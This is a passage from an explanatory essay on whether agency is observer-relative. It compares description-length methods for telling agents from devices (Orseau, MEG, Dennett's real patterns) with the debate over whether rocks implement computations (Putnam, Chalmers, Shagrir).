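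Jørgensen and colleagues also tested when it is useful to treat a country as one agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new results by giving each country its own utility function. When each country chose the median vote, the average error was 0.142, compared with 1.248 for assuming that nothing had changed. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 5.077, worse than the 4.645 for a constant prediction. An observer can choose to describe a country as an agent, but how well that description predicts the results depends on how the country makes decisions.

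### Changing the goal

No comparable law converts a score for one goal into a score for another. We can't calculate a mouse's MEG score for avoiding cats from its score for getting cheese. We have to go back to the mouse's behavior and calculate the second score from that, whereas the person on the platform never had to look at the passenger.

People can still have reasons for the goals they choose. Virgo and colleagues observe that a robot's goal may come from its designer's specification, while an organism's may represent a biologist's hypothesis about its evolution. They treat the behavior of the system and its surroundings as physical and testable, but the goal as imposed by the observer. If two observers impose different goals, the mathematics provides no way to convert one interpretation into the other.

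### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett thought that observers choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that the patterns it reveals don't depend on their choice. In *True Believers* (1981), he imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, including every movement of a stockbroker placing an order. But they would miss a real pattern if they didn't see that many other movements would have placed the same order.

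*Real Patterns* (1991) ties this idea to description length. A pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than copying them out in full, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, suppose 1,000 digits alternate between 0 and 1, except that a random 10% are flipped. Copying them takes 1,000 bits. Listing the exceptions takes about 469 bits, so if the rule takes 50, the whole description takes about 519.

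Someone else might prefer a more complicated rule that takes 233 bits and is wrong only 5% of the time. Listing its exceptions takes about 286 bits, so the total is again 519. Dennett accepted that two people could rely on different patterns in the same data and both do well. Their choice would depend on whether they minded complexity more than mistakes, but both patterns would be in the data.

So if "it takes the shortest route to the cheese" compresses a long record of a mouse's turns, Dennett can say the record really contains a pattern. It is less clear that the pattern has to be about a goal.

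### How much description length can settle

Orseau and colleagues compare descriptions that mention a goal with descriptions that don't. Suppose a cleaning robot takes the shortest route to its charger from any of 10,000 squares. A table listing one of four directions for each square takes 20,000 bits. If the observer already has a map and a way of planning routes, "reach the charger" might take only 300 bits.

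But a device program can contain the planner too, which is why the odds in favor of "agent" had a fixed limit in the most general version of the method. If the map and planner take 8,000 bits, the robot's device description needs at most 8,300. For any goal,

shortest device description ≤ shortest agent description + c₁,

where c₁ is the length of the map and planner.

There is a similar limit in the other direction if the observer allows every computable utility function. For any deterministic device, we can define a utility of 1 for doing exactly what the device's program would do and 0 for anything else. The best way to pursue that goal is to behave like the device. If it takes 100 bits to turn a program into such a goal, then

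shortest agent description ≤ shortest device description + c₂,

with c₂ = 100. A clockwork toy whose program takes 200 bits has an agent description of at most 300.

Both constants depend on the reference machine. On a machine with the map and planner built in, c₁ might be 10 bits, so the goal gives the robot's agent description almost no advantage. On a machine with the robot's table of routes built in as a 2-bit instruction, the device description takes 2 bits and the agent description can take up to 102, so the device description is shorter.

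The choice of reference machine usually matters less as the evidence grows. If a theory of the weather keeps making mistakes, the information needed to correct them eventually exceeds any constant. Here, each kind of description can simulate the other, so their lengths never differ by more than a fixed amount. The invariance theorem therefore can't guarantee that the same kind of description is shorter on every machine.

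This argument assumes that the planner is computable, which rules out the ideal agent that considers every computable environment. It also assumes that the observer allows contrived goals and takes seriously the possibility that an agent never makes mistakes. Orseau and colleagues sometimes average evenly over all error rates, which lowers the probability assigned to a perfectly consistent agent's actions by a factor of T + 1 after T steps, or about 10 bits after 1,000 steps. In one experiment they use only fifty error rates, including zero, which limits the reduction to a factor of 50, or less than 6 bits.

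The limits also disappear if the observer considers only a few goals. In the grid experiments, someone had chosen four colored balloons as the only possible goals, so the evidence that a triangle running in circles was a device could keep growing.

Orseau and colleagues' penalty on computing time weakens the first limit without restricting the goals. Each doubling of the running time adds roughly one bit, so a device that checks 2⁴⁰ routes gets a penalty of about 40 bits. The penalty for imitating an agent therefore grows with the difficulty of the planning, and c₁ is no longer a fixed limit. Doubling the penalty on goals weakens the other limit. If a device's program has ℓ bits, the penalty on the matching contrived goal is now 2(ℓ + 100) bits, so complicated devices can beat their imitations by a wide margin.

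These rules can give clear verdicts only because they don't count planning toward the complexity of agent descriptions. If planning counted for both agents and devices, a device could again imitate an agent with little added complexity. Leaving planning out makes sense for an observer who is already good at working out what others will do, as people are, but perhaps not for Dennett's Martians. Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence and call the question observer-relative, because the answer depends on what the observer knows and how efficiently the observer can use each kind of explanation.

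### Does a rock compute?

Agency seems to differ from computability here, because nobody has to choose a goal or a planner before asking whether addition is computable. But some philosophers have argued that what a physical object computes also depends on the observer.

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) describes an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1988. Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B. We can divide a rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages, and label its states A in the odd-numbered stages and B in the even-numbered ones. No state gets both labels, because the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice. With these labels, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the machine does. Similar labels would match the rock to any other machine without inputs. John Searle made the related claim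 that his wall could count as running the word processor Wordstar.

Chalmers replies that an implementation must match the machine's possible transitions as well as its actual ones. If the rock had been in a state labeled A under slightly different conditions, it might not have moved to one labeled B. The machine may also have states that this run never reached, which Putnam's labels don't cover.

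This reply needs more work than it first seems. Chalmers shows that any object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where we set it meets his improved condition for implementing every machine without inputs. Adding inputs to the machines helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose one device always outputs 0, and another checks whether each input is prime, then outputs 0 regardless. If we add a dial and a memory that records inputs to the first device, it also counts as implementing the prime-checker.

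Chalmers therefore requires a machine's state to have several parts, each corresponding to a separate region of the object. Putnam's trick then works only if every region stores information about all the others. With three regions, the object would have to triple in size at each step, growing by a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ in 100 steps. Chalmers admits that this requirement excludes false implementations only in practice and may also exclude some genuine ones.

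In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answers with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given run of a program. Chalmers accepts that the states can match but denies that this amounts to implementing the program. The definitions of agency divide in much the same way, since MEG scores what a system actually does, while the definition in *Discovering Agents* depends on what the system would do if its actions had different effects.

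Even on Chalmers's account, an object can carry out several computations at once, a difficulty Shagrir pursues in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*. For example, suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if high means 1 and low means 0, but "or" if those labels are swapped.

Chalmers grants that computational descriptions are observer-relative in this weak sense, because we can choose which one to use. But each description is objectively right or wrong. In this example, an exact law also connects the two labelings. Reversing every input and the output turns one function into the other, so we don't need to test the gate again. In that respect, changing the labels is more like changing the velocity frame than changing the goal.

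### Functions and physical systems

The contrast between agency and computability partly comes from comparing different kinds of things. Computability is a property of functions, and agency is a property of physical systems. It is fairer to compare each claim with its counterpart in the same column:

| | Mathematical claim | Physical claim |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | This function is computable | This device computes addition |
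| Agency | This policy is optimal for this environment and utility function | This animal is an agent |

The mathematical claims about computation and agency don't depend on who makes them, but the physical claims both need some way of connecting an object with the mathematics. Conditions like Chalmers's could help with agency as well as computation. For example, we could say that a thermostat pursues 20 degrees only if it would turn the heater off when the room became too warm. A thermostat with its switch stuck on would fail this test, even during a cold week when the heater needed to stay on anyway.

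Agency and computability still differ, because only some functions are computable, while every policy is optimal for some environment and utility function, as McGregor and colleagues showed with their doom environment.

Even so, physical computing has a version of the same problem. On Chalmers's account, every object implements a trivial one-state machine, so "this object implements some machine" is also true of everything. Calling something a computer is informative only when we say which computations we mean.

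### Holding the frame fixed

Differences in frame don't explain all the disagreement about agency. Two researchers can both draw the boundary around a mouse's body, use the same variables and take cheese as the goal, and still disagree about the clockwork mouse. *Discovering Agents* distinguishes it from a living mouse, but MEG doesn't.

Abel and colleagues could reply that a frame also includes a standard for adaptation, and that these researchers are using different standards. But if choosing a frame includes choosing between rival definitions, the verdict naturally depends on the frame, because the meaning of any disputed word depends on which definition we adopt.

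The third reading is more convincing about choices that remain open within a single definition. The method in *Agents and Devices* requires its user to choose a set of goals and a reference machine, and nothing about the mouse determines either choice. Turing's definition of computability doesn't leave choices of this kind to the person applying it.

Researchers could agree on a standard programming language and a standard list of goals, much as they use "visible light" to mean a fixed range of wavelengths. "This is an agent" would then be true or false without mentioning an observer. But a list of goals that suits someone studying bacteria would probably not suit someone testing whether an AI system is seeking power.
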